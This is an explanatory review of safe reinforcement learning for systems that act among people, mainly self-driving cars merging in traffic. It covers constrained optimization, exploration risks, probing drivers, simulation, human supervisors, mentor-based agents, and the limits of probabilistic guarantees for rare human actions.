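# Unpredictable human behaviour and unsafe exploration by learning systems deployed among people

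## Learning by trial, and what a safety guarantee promises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns how to act by trying actions and adjusting to the results. Researchers have used it to play games, control robots and drive simulated cars. It is difficult to use near people because the system must sometimes take an action before anyone can predict the result, which depends partly on what those people do next.

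A car learning to join a slow line of traffic from a side lane has to find out how small a gap it can merge into. The driver behind the gap may slow down to make room, or may speed up and close the gap. *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) simulates this situation. The simulated traffic moves at about 5 metres per second. Each car is 4 metres long and some gaps are shorter than 2 metres, so the merging car often cannot get in unless another driver yields.

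Every half second the learning system receives a description of the situation, called the state. Here the state includes each car's distance to the merge point, speed and acceleration, plus a number between 0 and 1 for how cooperative each other driver is. The merging car's sensors can measure the positions and speeds of four neighbouring cars, but not the cooperation numbers. The system then picks one of seven actions: five small adjustments to its acceleration (one of them zero), a hard brake, or a release of the brake. It receives a reward of plus 1 for reaching a point 50 metres past the merge, minus 1 for a collision, and nothing for waiting. Later rewards count for 5% less with each step, which favours merging early. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that selects an action in each situation, and training adjusts it to increase the reward.

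A learning system can't improve its policy without sometimes departing from it. This is called exploration, and it means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. Bouton and colleagues used a very simple kind, in which the system picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise follows its policy. They let ε fall to 0.01 by the end of training. At two decisions a second, that still leaves about one random action every 50 seconds, and one in seven of those is a hard brake. This harms nobody in a simulator, but on a real slip road, a car near the end of its training would brake hard for no reason about every six minutes.

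The finished policy crashed in about 2% of 1,000 test merges. When the researchers supplied the cooperation numbers, or had the system estimate them from how each driver moved, the rate fell to about 0.6%. Bouton and colleagues accept that a real car would need a separate safety mechanism, and that their simulated drivers may not match human ones.

### A limit on average cost

The reward can favour a policy that crashes often over one that never tries to merge. A merge earns 1 and a collision loses 1, so a policy that succeeds 60% of the time and crashes 40% of the time scores about 0.2 per attempt before discounting, while a policy that never tries scores 0. A designer could raise the penalty, but would then have to guess how many successful merges a collision is worth.

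The usual alternative keeps harm out of the reward and gives it a budget of its own. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, set the problem out in what is now the standard way. Write r for the reward at each step, c for a cost that records unsafe events, γ for the discount (0.95 in the merging example) and E for the average over all the ways an episode might go. The system should find the policy that

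maximises E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where d is a limit that the designer chooses.

The weakness is that the limit applies only to the expectation, E. Suppose that forcing another driver to brake costs 1, a collision costs 1,000, and d is 1 per merge, leaving discounting aside. A policy that makes somebody brake at every merge has an average cost of 1. So does a policy that merges cleanly 999 times and crashes on the thousandth. Both meet the limit, but the second would be expected to cause 100 collisions in a fleet that makes 100,000 merges. Raising the cost of a collision to 10,000 would reduce the number the limit allows to 10. As long as d is above zero, no finite cost reduces it to zero. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) make the same criticism in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, that the expected-cost limit treats rare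 severe events as equal to frequent mild ones.

Averaging can hide bad situations as well as bad outcomes. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) gives an example from a simulated robot task with a cost limit of 10. The expected cost met the limit when averaged over situations, but exceeded it in half of the sampled situations. Similarly, a car could meet its limit on average because comfortable merges in light traffic offset dangerous ones in heavy traffic.

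Training with d set to zero may still produce a policy that commits violations. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue in *SB-TRPO* that zero is the right target wherever a violation means catastrophe. They trained policies with eleven methods, including their own, on simulated tasks with the aim of no violations at all. In one of the harder tasks, a wheeled robot had to reach a goal without touching hazards. The safest method avoided violations in 89% of episodes, but it earned negative reward, which means it was safe largely because it failed at the task. Their own method made progress towards the goal and avoided violations in 66% of episodes.

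The formula also covers only the final policy, not the policies the system follows during training. Suppose the merging car crashes in 2% of its first 1,000 merges before the rate falls to one in 1,000. Those early merges produce about 20 collisions, twenty times the permitted rate, yet the final policy still satisfies the constraint. Safe exploration is the harder task of keeping harm within a set limit while the system learns by acting. Wagner and colleagues do not address it, and assume that training happens in simulation or a similarly contained setting.

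Achiam and colleagues did try to cover the learning period, by proving that after each update of their method the expected cost is at most d plus an error term, √(2s)·γe/(1−γ)². The largest permitted size of an update is s, and e is the largest change in expected future cost, in any state, from taking the new policy's action instead of the old one's. With γ at 0.99 and s at 0.01, the settings Wagner and colleagues used for this method, the error term is about 1,400 times e. If no single step can cost more than 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules nothing out once e exceeds about 0.07. The method kept to its limits in the original paper's simulated robot tasks, but the bound is too loose to explain why. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list the method as having no theoretical guarantee of safety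 during or after training.

Their survey finds that methods built on a cumulative cost are usually meant to ensure safety only after learning has settled, while those that cover training tend to impose a limit at every step. Some early harm may be unavoidable for a system that starts with no model of its surroundings. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) presents a method that learns this way and describes its initial burst of violations as "an inevitable reality".

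### Three forms of guarantee

A safety guarantee is a proved statement that, if listed assumptions hold, harm will not occur or its probability will stay below a stated limit. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, point out that such guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure built into the problem statement. When people are in the scene, some of those assumptions are about them.

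A guarantee that **expected cost stays at or below d** requires the least from the designer, who needs no model of other drivers because the system estimates its average cost from experience. The guarantee assumes that the drivers the car meets later will respond, on average, like the drivers it learned from. If most drivers in training were patient and the car then moves to a city with fewer patient drivers, the average changes and the guarantee no longer holds. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee does not limit the cost of any particular merge.

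**Probability of failure at most δ.** Under this guarantee, the chance of entering an unsafe state at any time during a stated period is at most a failure threshold, δ. The period matters because a given δ for each merge is a far weaker guarantee than the same δ for a year of driving. To compute the chance of failure, the designer needs a probability distribution over other people's actions that is accurate for the unusual actions that lead to crashes as well as the common ones. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that methods of this type sometimes fail to detect an unsafe action.

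A limit on average cost also limits the probability of failure if the cost is exactly 1 for each unsafe step, without discounting. The average cost is then the expected number of unsafe steps, and the chance of at least one unsafe step can never exceed that number, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to connect the two kinds of limit. Keeping the average at or below δ therefore keeps the probability of failure at or below δ. The problem in the earlier example came from putting braking and crashing on one scale. A designer who counts only crashes avoids it, but then has to estimate the average of something that almost never happens.

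The strongest form, a **worst-case** guarantee, covers every movement the other people might make within a specified set, however improbable. It needs no probabilities, but it holds only if nobody leaves the set, and the set is hard to choose in the merging example. If it contains everything a car can physically do, it includes a driver who never yields, and a 4-metre car cannot enter a 2-metre gap in front of that driver. The guarantee then holds only because the car stays where it is. Similarly, a policy that Bouton and colleagues trained directly in dense traffic stopped in the merge lane, avoided collisions and never merged. If the set contains only reasonable driving, the car can move, but the guarantee no longer covers drivers who behave unreasonably.

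Many designers take the narrower set and adjust their safety guarantee to match. Krasowski and colleagues report that in practice safety is often reduced to "legal or passive safety", under which an unavoidable collision that someone else causes does not count as a failure. This standard is defensible for assigning blame, but the person in the other car may still be hurt.

*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends soft penalties while the system trains and a hard filter on its actions once it is in use. Such a filter is a kind of shield, which blocks or replaces actions that could lead to an unsafe state. This advice suits a system that trains in simulation, but it is much less useful for one that has to learn among people, because the penalties permit violations during training, when those people are exposed.

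### What makes people unpredictable

The word "unpredictable" covers at least three different things, and more data helps with only one of them.

One kind of uncertainty comes from chance variation. Suppose 70% of drivers yield at a certain merge, and the car can't measure anything that separates those who will yield from those who won't. An estimate of that 70% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points after 100 observed merges and under half a point after 10,000, but the next driver still has a 30% chance of not yielding. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more records of the same kind don't reduce it.

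The 4.6 points are ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, which is the kind that data reduces. A system can be ignorant about drivers in general, which takes many observations of many drivers to correct, or about the particular driver alongside, which takes a few seconds of watching. Suppose the car starts at even odds that the driver alongside will cooperate, then detects that driver slowing slightly, as 60% of cooperative drivers do and 20% of the rest. Bayes' rule raises the odds of cooperation to three to one.

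Drivers' behaviour can easily look random to a system that lacks information about them. In the merging simulator, each driver follows a fixed rule once the cooperation number is set, so the drivers' responses contain no randomness. But if a policy cannot measure that number, two drivers at the same distance and speed will seem to yield or not at random. Bouton and colleagues also tested a planning program that searched ahead through possible futures. It had no collisions in 1,000 merges when it was given the exact driver model and every cooperation number, but its collision rate was well above 1% when it used a fixed guess about cooperation instead. The difference was due to the missing information about the drivers. It is unclear how much of the apparent randomness of real drivers better sensors would remove in the same way.

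Behaviour also changes over time. If a new road layout makes drivers less willing to yield, 10,000 old observations give a very precise estimate of a rate that no longer holds, and more old data would, if anything, add confidence to the wrong number. New data helps only if it arrives faster than the behaviour changes. In *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe two main obstacles to using reinforcement learning with people. People's needs and preferences differ between individuals and drift from one deployment to the next, and the system gets too few interactions to learn from, partly because exploration risks harming someone. Safety proofs commonly leave out change over time. Krasowski and colleagues, for instance, assume that the probabilities of what follows each action stay fixed.

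### Why a person is not like the wind

Engineers have long built machines that stay safe under disturbances they cannot predict. A drone's designer does not know when the next gust will come, but can specify the strongest gust the drone must withstand and prove that the controller can handle anything weaker. Brunke and colleagues describe this approach, called robust control, as providing a guarantee against disturbances within bounds fixed in advance. Treating the other driver as one more disturbance works badly, for three reasons.

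Sensors cannot detect people's intentions. A driver who is about to yield can have the same position and speed as one who is about to close the gap when the merging car must commit. *Intent-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2023) discusses an earlier merging policy that had a high success rate but still had collisions. Its developers suspected that hidden intentions were one of the causes.

People also break the rules that safety proofs assume they follow. The physical limits on a car's movement are reliable but too wide to drive by, as the 2-metre gap shows, so designers narrow them with assumptions about lanes, signals and right of way. The atmosphere limits how strong a gust can be, but a driver can run a red light at any time, and the proof does not hold when one does.

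The deepest difference between people and a disturbance like wind is that people react to the machine. *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017) observes that automated cars typically treat people as obstacles, and tests a planner that takes their responses into account. At a junction where the planner's goal was for the human driver to go first, its car began to back up, which made it safer for the other driver to proceed. In a driving simulator, this planner earned significantly more reward from people's responses than one that treated people as obstacles. The model assumes that people respond rationally to what the car does. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) disputes that assumption and warns that planners that exploit people's reactions are making cars more aggressive, which in turn affects how people behave.

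*A Human-Centered Safe Robot Reinforcement Learning Framework with Interactive Behaviors* (Gu, Kshirsagar and colleagues, 2023) finds that most work on safe robot learning leaves out this mutual influence. The omission matters particularly for learning, because each change to the merging car's policy may change how other drivers act, which is what the system is trying to estimate. Wind measurements from a cautious drone, by contrast, remain valid for a bold one. Records of how drivers treat a hesitant car are not enough to determine how they would treat a pushy one, and the direct way to find out is to have the car drive more aggressively.

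## How untested actions come to be tried among people

A self-driving car may take an untested action near other drivers for several reasons. It may be trying random actions while still learning its policy, or deliberately testing how a nearby driver reacts. Its finished policy may have encountered a situation that never came up in training, or its manufacturer may have changed the software overnight. Only the random trials and the deliberate tests count as exploration in the strict sense.

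### Trial and error during learning

The merging car of Bouton and colleagues explored by occasionally picking a random action. An optimistic system instead gives each rarely tried action the highest value consistent with its data, then takes the action with the highest value. If such a system controlled a car that had never entered a 2-metre gap, it would value entering one as if the drivers behind such gaps yield, and the car would keep entering them until enough collisions had lowered the estimate.

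Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Driving using Safe Reinforcement Learning*, counted the collisions from ordinary trial and error on a simulated two-lane motorway. About 14.5% of training epochs ended in a collision, and 3.46% of trials still did after the policy had settled. Most of the collisions happened because the car could not estimate what the other drivers intended. Either it changed lanes into another car, or another car moved into its lane too suddenly for it to react.

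The researchers then added a supervisor that predicted each neighbouring driver's lane changes and replaced unsafe actions, and collisions during training fell to zero. The supervisor used a model in which a driver weighs lost time against the threat of a crash, with parameters fitted to that driver. On a real motorway, most neighbouring drivers are strangers, so the car would have no fitted parameters for them.

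There is no public record of a robotaxi operator letting a policy learn this way on public roads, with the network changing as the car drives. Operators publish little about their training, so the lack of a record is weaker evidence that this doesn't happen than a clear statement from them would be. Some systems do learn online among people where the actions are milder. Gazi and colleagues describe phone apps that learn when to send a health prompt, and clinical trials have tested some of them. A badly timed prompt may lead the user to delete the app, which is a harm, but a much smaller one than a collision.

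### Finished policies and fleet-wide updates

A neural network returns an action for any input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data. A merging policy trained only among cars will still pick one of its seven actions when it meets a cyclist, and nothing in the output marks the choice as a guess. The action is as untested as a random one, but it is not exploration, because nobody chose to run a test and nobody learns from the result unless engineers later look at the log. Most public crash evidence concerns finished systems that a person surprised in this way, so it is a poor guide to how dangerous it would be for a system to learn on the road.

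A software update can introduce a new action on many roads at once. Suppose a fleet of 3,000 cars makes 20 merges per car per day, and a new release raises the collision rate from one in 100,000 merges to one in 10,000. The expected number of collisions on the first day rises from 0.6 to 6. An operator can limit the exposure by sending the release to 30 cars first, which lowers the expected number to 0.06 a day. But the first collision would then take about 17 days on average, and a single collision would not establish that the rate had changed.

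An operator may be learning by trial if it watches what a software update does and revises the next one, even though no individual car explores when it receives the update. Gazi and colleagues treat this cycle of deployment, analysis and redeployment as part of how reinforcement learning works in practice. Updates can deliver repairs as well as faults. Waymo, for example, issued a software recall because its cars had passed stopped school buses.

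### Probing a driver to learn the driver's style

Drivers often test one another, for example by drifting towards the line before a lane change to see whether the car behind makes room. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner that works out such moves without a programmer scripting them.

The planner keeps a belief b, which here is the probability that the other driver is attentive rather than distracted. It measures its uncertainty by the entropy H(b), which is highest at even odds and zero when the car is sure. It then looks for the actions that maximise the expected value of

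H(b before) − H(b after) + λ · r,

where r is the reward for ordinary driving, including avoiding collisions, and λ is a weight that the researchers set by experiment. The first two terms are the information gained. To predict that gain, the planner needs a model of how each kind of driver would react. Sadigh and colleagues assumed that drivers choose whatever maximises their own reward, as if they knew the car's plan in advance, and that distracted drivers put less weight on avoiding collisions.

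Suppose a car starts with even odds that a driver is attentive or distracted, which is one bit of entropy. If the car stays in its lane, both kinds of driver carry on as before and it learns nothing. If it nudges towards the other lane, 90% of attentive drivers slow down but only 20% of distracted ones do. The probability that the driver is attentive rises to 82% if the driver slows and falls to 11% if not. The expected information gain from the nudge is about 0.4 bits.

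The nudge provides information only because the two kinds of driver react to it differently. Distracted drivers often fail to make room, so the nudge is informative partly because it is dangerous with them. Collision avoidance is only a weighted term in the formula, so a large enough gain in information could in principle outweigh it.

Eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26 tried the system in a driving simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In some runs they paid attention to the road, and in others they played a game on a phone. The simulated car nudged into their lane, braked in front of them or crept into an intersection. The car identified the driver's state more accurately than a version that only observed. When the driver was distracted, the car tended to move back into its lane, brake less hard or back out of the intersection. The estimates were still far from certain. Averaged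 over both versions, the estimated probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones.

This is exploration in the strict sense because the car acts to learn about one driver, even if its policy never changes. Sadigh and colleagues did not test whether people accept being probed. They assumed that the driver's state stays fixed, but acknowledged that a probe might make a defensive driver aggressive. A later study, *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023), again found that probing had advantages over passive learning in simulated driving, and kept the assumption of a fixed human model.

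Pandya and Liu (2022), in *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction*, tested what happens to this kind of learning when a safety controller replaces the dangerous probes. They simulated a person who walks towards a goal and moves away from a nearby robot. The robot starts with a wrong estimate of the rule the person follows, and corrects it at every step. They compared a robot that simply headed for its own goal with one that sought out the states where it was most uncertain and one that avoided those states.

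When the robot was unsure only about how the person reacted to it, the uncertainty-seeking strategy produced much better predictions in new situations than heading for the goal did. The cautious robot moved away from the person, so it could easily predict the person's path but learned little about how the person would react to a robot nearby.

The safety controller intervened an average of 19.7 times per 100 steps for the uncertainty-seeking robot, against 6.3 for the goal-directed one and 0.9 for the cautious one. It also made the uncertainty-seeking robot's final model worse, because the most informative positions were closer to the person than the controller allowed. When Pandya and Liu made the simulated person react from further away, the controller no longer reduced learning significantly. Safe probing can therefore work when people respond before the robot gets too close, but a distracted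 driver, the person the car most needs to identify, may not respond that early.

The controller allows for human movements within three standard deviations of the prediction, which covers 99.7% of cases if the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty is right. This range applies to each step separately, so if the errors were independent, 100 steps close to the limit would carry a 26% chance of at least one movement outside this range, although the safety margin might still prevent contact. No real people took part, and in the main experiments the simulated person followed a rule of the same mathematical form as the one the robot was fitting, so real people will be harder for the robot to learn.

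### Learning on real roads

Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, trained a small electric car to follow a lane by trial and error on 250 metres of private road, with one forward-facing camera and a safety driver. The reward was forward speed, and an attempt ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 kilometres per hour. The policy began with random settings, so the early driving was very poor.

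The researchers added random noise to the steering and speed commands so that the system would explore. They had to tune the noise with the safety driver in mind, because mild noise that dies away quickly is easier for a driver to anticipate, but stronger noise exposes the system to a wider range of situations.

The better of two versions first compressed the camera image. It learned in 11 attempts, covering 195.5 metres in about 15 minutes of training, and then drove the whole route without intervention. The version that learned from raw images needed 35 attempts and 37 minutes, and the safety driver had to take over once in the test. A car that drove straight ahead at constant speed needed a takeover every 22.7 metres.

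The system learned its driving policy on the road. The researchers used simulation, which they found essential, to choose the settings of the learning method, such as the learning rate and the rules for ending an attempt. The trial involved almost no learning about people. The system had an "undo" command that restored the policy to its state before an attempt, and a common reason for using it was that other drivers wanted to use the road. The experiment showed that a car can explore physically with a person on board at very low speed, but it provides no evidence about exploring in traffic.

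*Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) reports a much larger trial, in which Jang and colleagues ran learned controllers on 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 in Tennessee in November 2022. The controllers were meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves, in which one driver's braking spreads backwards through the traffic. The vehicles drove in ordinary traffic, but the controllers had learned beforehand in simulation. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one controller for the same motorway, which was trained in a one-lane simulator that replayed recorded journeys. The trial is good evidence that policies learned in simulation can run among people at some scale, but it doesn't show that a policy can safely learn among them.

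### Simulated people

Simulation is the main way to avoid exploring near people, and its value depends on how the simulated people behave. The simplest method replays recordings of real traffic, so the other cars move exactly as they were recorded, whatever the learning car does. This is a reasonable approximation when the learning car is only following another car, because the driver in front seldom reacts much to the car behind. It fails for merging, because a recorded driver cannot slow down to make room and will drive straight through a car that has pulled into the gap.

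Simulated road users that react to the learning car solve that problem, but the policy will learn to exploit whatever they do. If every simulated driver yields, then under the merging reward from the previous section, a policy that cuts in immediately earns 1, ignoring the time the merge takes, while one that waits five seconds for a proper gap earns about 0.6 after discounting. Training will therefore favour cutting in.

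If that policy is then used among drivers of whom 30% do not yield, and each refusal ends in a collision, cutting in is worth 0.7 minus 0.3, or 0.4, so waiting would be the better choice. Testing in the original simulator would never reveal the mistake, because every driver there yields and no collisions occur, and more training there would only reinforce the choice to cut in.

In self-play, copies of the learning policy drive the other vehicles, so the policy doesn't train among drivers who simply accommodate it. As it gets better at exploiting weak drivers, the drivers around it improve too. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving without any human driving data. The policy achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated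 driving between incidents.

These impressive results make it harder to argue that a car must explore on public roads to learn to drive well. But copies of one policy can settle on shared habits that people do not have, such as taking a very small gap as a signal to move in. Testing the policy on recorded human traffic can reveal some of these habits, but it cannot show how a person would have responded if the policy had acted differently from the recorded car.

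The developers of a racing policy for the video game Gran Turismo dealt with this risk by training it against a varied population of opponents instead of relying on pure self-play. The policy beat champion human players. Gazi and colleagues point out that it trained entirely in simulation and stayed fixed during the races. It also competed in the same game it had trained in, an advantage no road car has, so only the human opponents were new.

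### Human supervisors

When a system has to learn in the physical world, a person usually stands by to take over. Kendall and colleagues relied on such a person for both safety and the training signal. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, measured how consistently operators judge when to take over. They collected 100 videos of robot failures from 52 object-handling tasks. Two operators watched each video five times and marked when they would step in.

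Each operator's timing was often inconsistent. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over 10 frames, or a third of a second. For the second operator, 39% differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13% by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds. A car moving at 5 metres per second covers 1.7 metres in a third of a second and almost 17 metres in 3.3 seconds. The experiment used only two people, who were watching videos of robot arms, so these figures should not be applied directly to safety drivers. However, they suggest that a safety case should treat the supervisor's timing as a range.

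An operator's inconsistent timing also affects what the system learns. Zhang and colleagues gave their robot a penalty of 1 for the step just before an intervention and a reward of 10 for finishing the task. If the operator steps in late, the penalty applies to a later action than the one that caused the trouble. The same action may also be penalised only some of the time if the operator doesn't always step in. A method that learns only the average result of each action doesn't capture this variation.

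The GAINS method estimates the range of results that might follow an action. It samples several candidate actions and chooses the one whose less favourable outcomes are best on average. In a simulated box-arranging task it succeeded 94% of the time, 44 percentage points more than an earlier method that also learned from interventions. Without this cautious choice of actions, success fell by 13.4% and there were on average 28 more safety violations during training. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, the robot exceeded a 90% success rate within an hour.

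Safety and learning did not always improve together. When the researchers replaced their way of scaling errors with the standard one, violations fell but success also fell by 30.7%, because the robot became too cautious to make progress. In the simulated experiments, people chose when to intervene, but a trained policy supplied the correcting movement. In that respect the task was easier than real supervision, where a safety driver has to get both the timing and the movement right.

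### Optimal learning and irreversible harm

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes ergodicity, meaning that a system can get from any state to any other. Under this assumption, every mistake is recoverable, and enough exploration eventually finds the best policy. A fatal collision violates the assumption. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved how badly exploration can end without ergodicity.

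Their result concerns asymptotically optimal agents, which, in every environment a computer could simulate, must eventually do as well as anyone could from their current position. The researchers also assume that no course of action in the real environment gives near-maximal reward forever, which they call the "No Heaven" assumption. Under the stronger of two versions of optimality, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of the agent's reach. The paper's title refers to the agent's own destruction, but the theorem covers any event, including a bystander's death.

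The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent tries some behaviour a certain number of times and then never again. Another possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but one more try there would bring maximal reward forever. The agent cannot tell the two environments apart, so it would also stop trying the behaviour in the second one and fail to be optimal there, which contradicts the definition. It must therefore keep trying every behaviour, without end, in every kind of situation that keeps recurring.

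The second step is to calculate the chance of avoiding disaster over repeated tries. If some behaviour causes a disaster with a probability of at least ε each time, the chance of avoiding one through n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. With ε at one in 1,000, this limit is about 37% after 1,000 tries and less than one in 20,000 after 10,000. The agent can avoid eventual disaster only by losing the ability to cause it.

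The theorem gives no date by which the disaster must occur, and no car on the road is asymptotically optimal in this sense. The theorem also does not apply to a policy that trained in simulation and then stopped learning. It does rule out a guarantee that a system will both find the best behaviour in any possible world and never risk anything irreversible. Better engineering cannot change this, so a designer has to give up at least one part of that guarantee.

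One option is to give up the guarantee of finding the best policy. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which an agent can collect a reliable reward of 0.5 at every step, or use a step to check whether a better option has opened up and earn nothing if it hasn't. Early on, checking is worthwhile. After a failed check at step 100, the agent puts the odds at 102 to 1 against the better option ever opening. Another check is then worth at most about 0.46, less than the reliable 0.5, so the agent stops checking for good, which is sensible given its beliefs even though they might be wrong.

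Another option is to let someone else explore. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, Mentee, that explores only by handing control to a mentor, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. They proved that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often. The proof assumes that the agent considers the true environment and the mentor's true policy possible from the start. In a small grid world with hidden traps, Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps and scored higher than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into the traps. Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor, but it may still cause a disaster when acting on its own mistaken beliefs.

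Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) address that remaining danger in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but assigns some probability to a reward of −L, where L is a large number. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. If it assigns probability p to being stuck at −L from now on, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, which must happen once p reaches 2/(L + 1), or one in 500 when L is 999.

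The agent also starts handovers at random in order to learn from its mentors, with a probability of 10% at step 1,000 and 1% at step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that it learns to perform about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. Their safety theorem states that the agent acting on its own will never be the first to trigger an event E, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise the event, and C is a constant. If the mentors never trigger the event, the agent never does either.

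This guarantee requires a much larger L for the harms that matter most on a road, because each extra bit in the program needed to detect a harm doubles the L required. A short program can detect that a car has exceeded a certain speed, but detecting from sensor data that a pedestrian has been hurt would take a far longer one. The proved upper bound on the number of safety handovers grows in proportion to L, so a guarantee against a complicated harm may allow an enormous number of them. The agent also avoids new things that are harmless or useful, because it cannot distinguish them from dangerous ones.

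Both safety results are mathematical so far. The agent is not computable, and Ebtekar and Cohen report no experiments. They again assume that the true environment is among those the agent considers, and that a mentor is available whenever the agent needs one. In one way this is easier for people than ordinary supervision, because the agent decides when to hand over control and the mentor does not have to spot the danger first. But the mentor needs to have a safe action available at that moment, and a safety driver who receives control when the car is already halfway into a 2-metre gap may not have one.

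## Why rare human actions cannot be estimated well enough

A self-driving car has to predict where other road users will be a few seconds later, whether or not it is still learning. This is usually fairly easy, because most drivers continue much as they were. But a guarantee with a very low failure threshold also has to cover unusual actions, and traffic recordings contain few examples of those.

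### From observed motion to a prediction set

A predictor takes a short record of each nearby person's movement, often two to five seconds long, the positions of other road users, and sometimes a map. It then computes a probability distribution over where the person will be at each moment of the next few seconds. The designer draws a region around the likely positions at each moment that contains all but a fraction δ of the probability. These regions make up the prediction set, and the planner keeps the car out of them.

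Many predictors describe each future position with a two-dimensional Gaussian, the equivalent of a bell curve on a flat surface. It has a centre, μ, which is the most likely position, and a covariance, Σ, which records how far and in which directions the position may vary. The region for threshold δ is the ellipse of positions x for which

(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ≤ 2 ln(1/δ).

The left-hand side is the squared distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations. Suppose the standard deviation is half a metre in every direction. The region has a radius of about 1.5 metres when δ is 0.01, and about 3 metres when δ is 10⁻⁸. Making the guarantee a million times stricter only doubles the radius, because Gaussian probabilities fall so fast with distance. The same Gaussian puts the chance of a departure of at least 3.5 metres, roughly the width of a lane, at about two in 100 billion. If one driver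 in 100,000 swerves that far, the predictor's estimate is too low by a factor of more than 400,000.

A violation occurs when somebody leaves the prediction set. If δ applies separately to every 10 seconds of driving, the average time between violations is 10 seconds divided by δ.

| δ per 10 seconds | Radius of the Gaussian region, in standard deviations | Average driving time between violations |
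|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 3.3 minutes |
| 0.01 | 3.0 | 17 minutes |
| 0.001 | 3.7 | 2.8 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 5.7 | 27,800 hours |
| 10⁻⁸ | 6.1 | 278,000 hours |

A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 10 hours a day would have about 10,800 violations a day if δ were 0.001, and about one every nine days if δ were 10⁻⁸.

Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) argue in *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* that cars need thresholds of about 10⁻⁸. They estimate from US road-safety data that human drivers already achieve better than 10⁻⁷. The lowest threshold they found in earlier work on safe planning around people was 0.001, and for several kinds of model it was 0.01 or 0.05.

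Recent tests use similar levels. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compares methods at a δ of 0.1 on nuScenes, a public collection of urban driving recordings. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) calibrates its regions to contain 95% of true positions. Both use conformal prediction, which uses past errors to set the size of the regions.

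### A test on German motorways

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the common models of human uncertainty stay accurate as δ falls. They used highD, a dataset of vehicle movements recorded by drones above German motorways, and cut it into 10-second trajectories. The first two seconds and the positions and speeds of surrounding cars were the observation, and the remaining eight seconds were the movement to predict.

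The researchers made the task much easier than real driving in three ways. For every test trajectory, the training data contained others that stayed within two feet of it for the first two seconds, in similar surroundings, so no test situation was unfamiliar. The researchers also gave the models the lane each driver would end up in. Finally, they counted a violation only if the car left the predicted region within two seconds, reasoning that a real planner would have replanned by then.

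The Gaussian model was reasonable for δ of 0.01 or more and highly inaccurate below that. A mixture of several Gaussians can represent distinct choices, such as turning left or right, but mixtures of two to four did no better at low δ. The models tested often misestimated the probabilities of rare movements by several orders of magnitude. The noisy-rational model, which treats people as approximately maximising a reward, reduces to a Gaussian in this setting, so it has the same errors.

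More data does not correct a fitted distribution that has the wrong shape. Cheng and colleagues showed this with artificial points whose true distribution they knew. They fitted a Gaussian to 10,000 points and tested it on 10 million more. The fit predicted violations well when the points were Gaussian, but when the researchers mixed in non-uniform noise, violations were more than ten times as common as predicted. Adding training points did not reduce the error.

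Regions wide enough to cover rare swerves leave little room to drive, and so do worst-case guarantees. On the motorway data, a region of five standard deviations already extended into the neighbouring lanes.

Quantile regression does not assume a shape for the distribution. In this experiment, it found the smallest convex tube containing a fraction 1 − δ of the recorded trajectories. It was much more accurate than the Gaussian for δ above 0.1, but its accuracy fell quickly below that. Placing the boundary accurately requires some trajectories outside it, and at low δ there are hardly any. In a set of 40,000 trajectories, the expected number of one-in-100-million movements is 0.0004.

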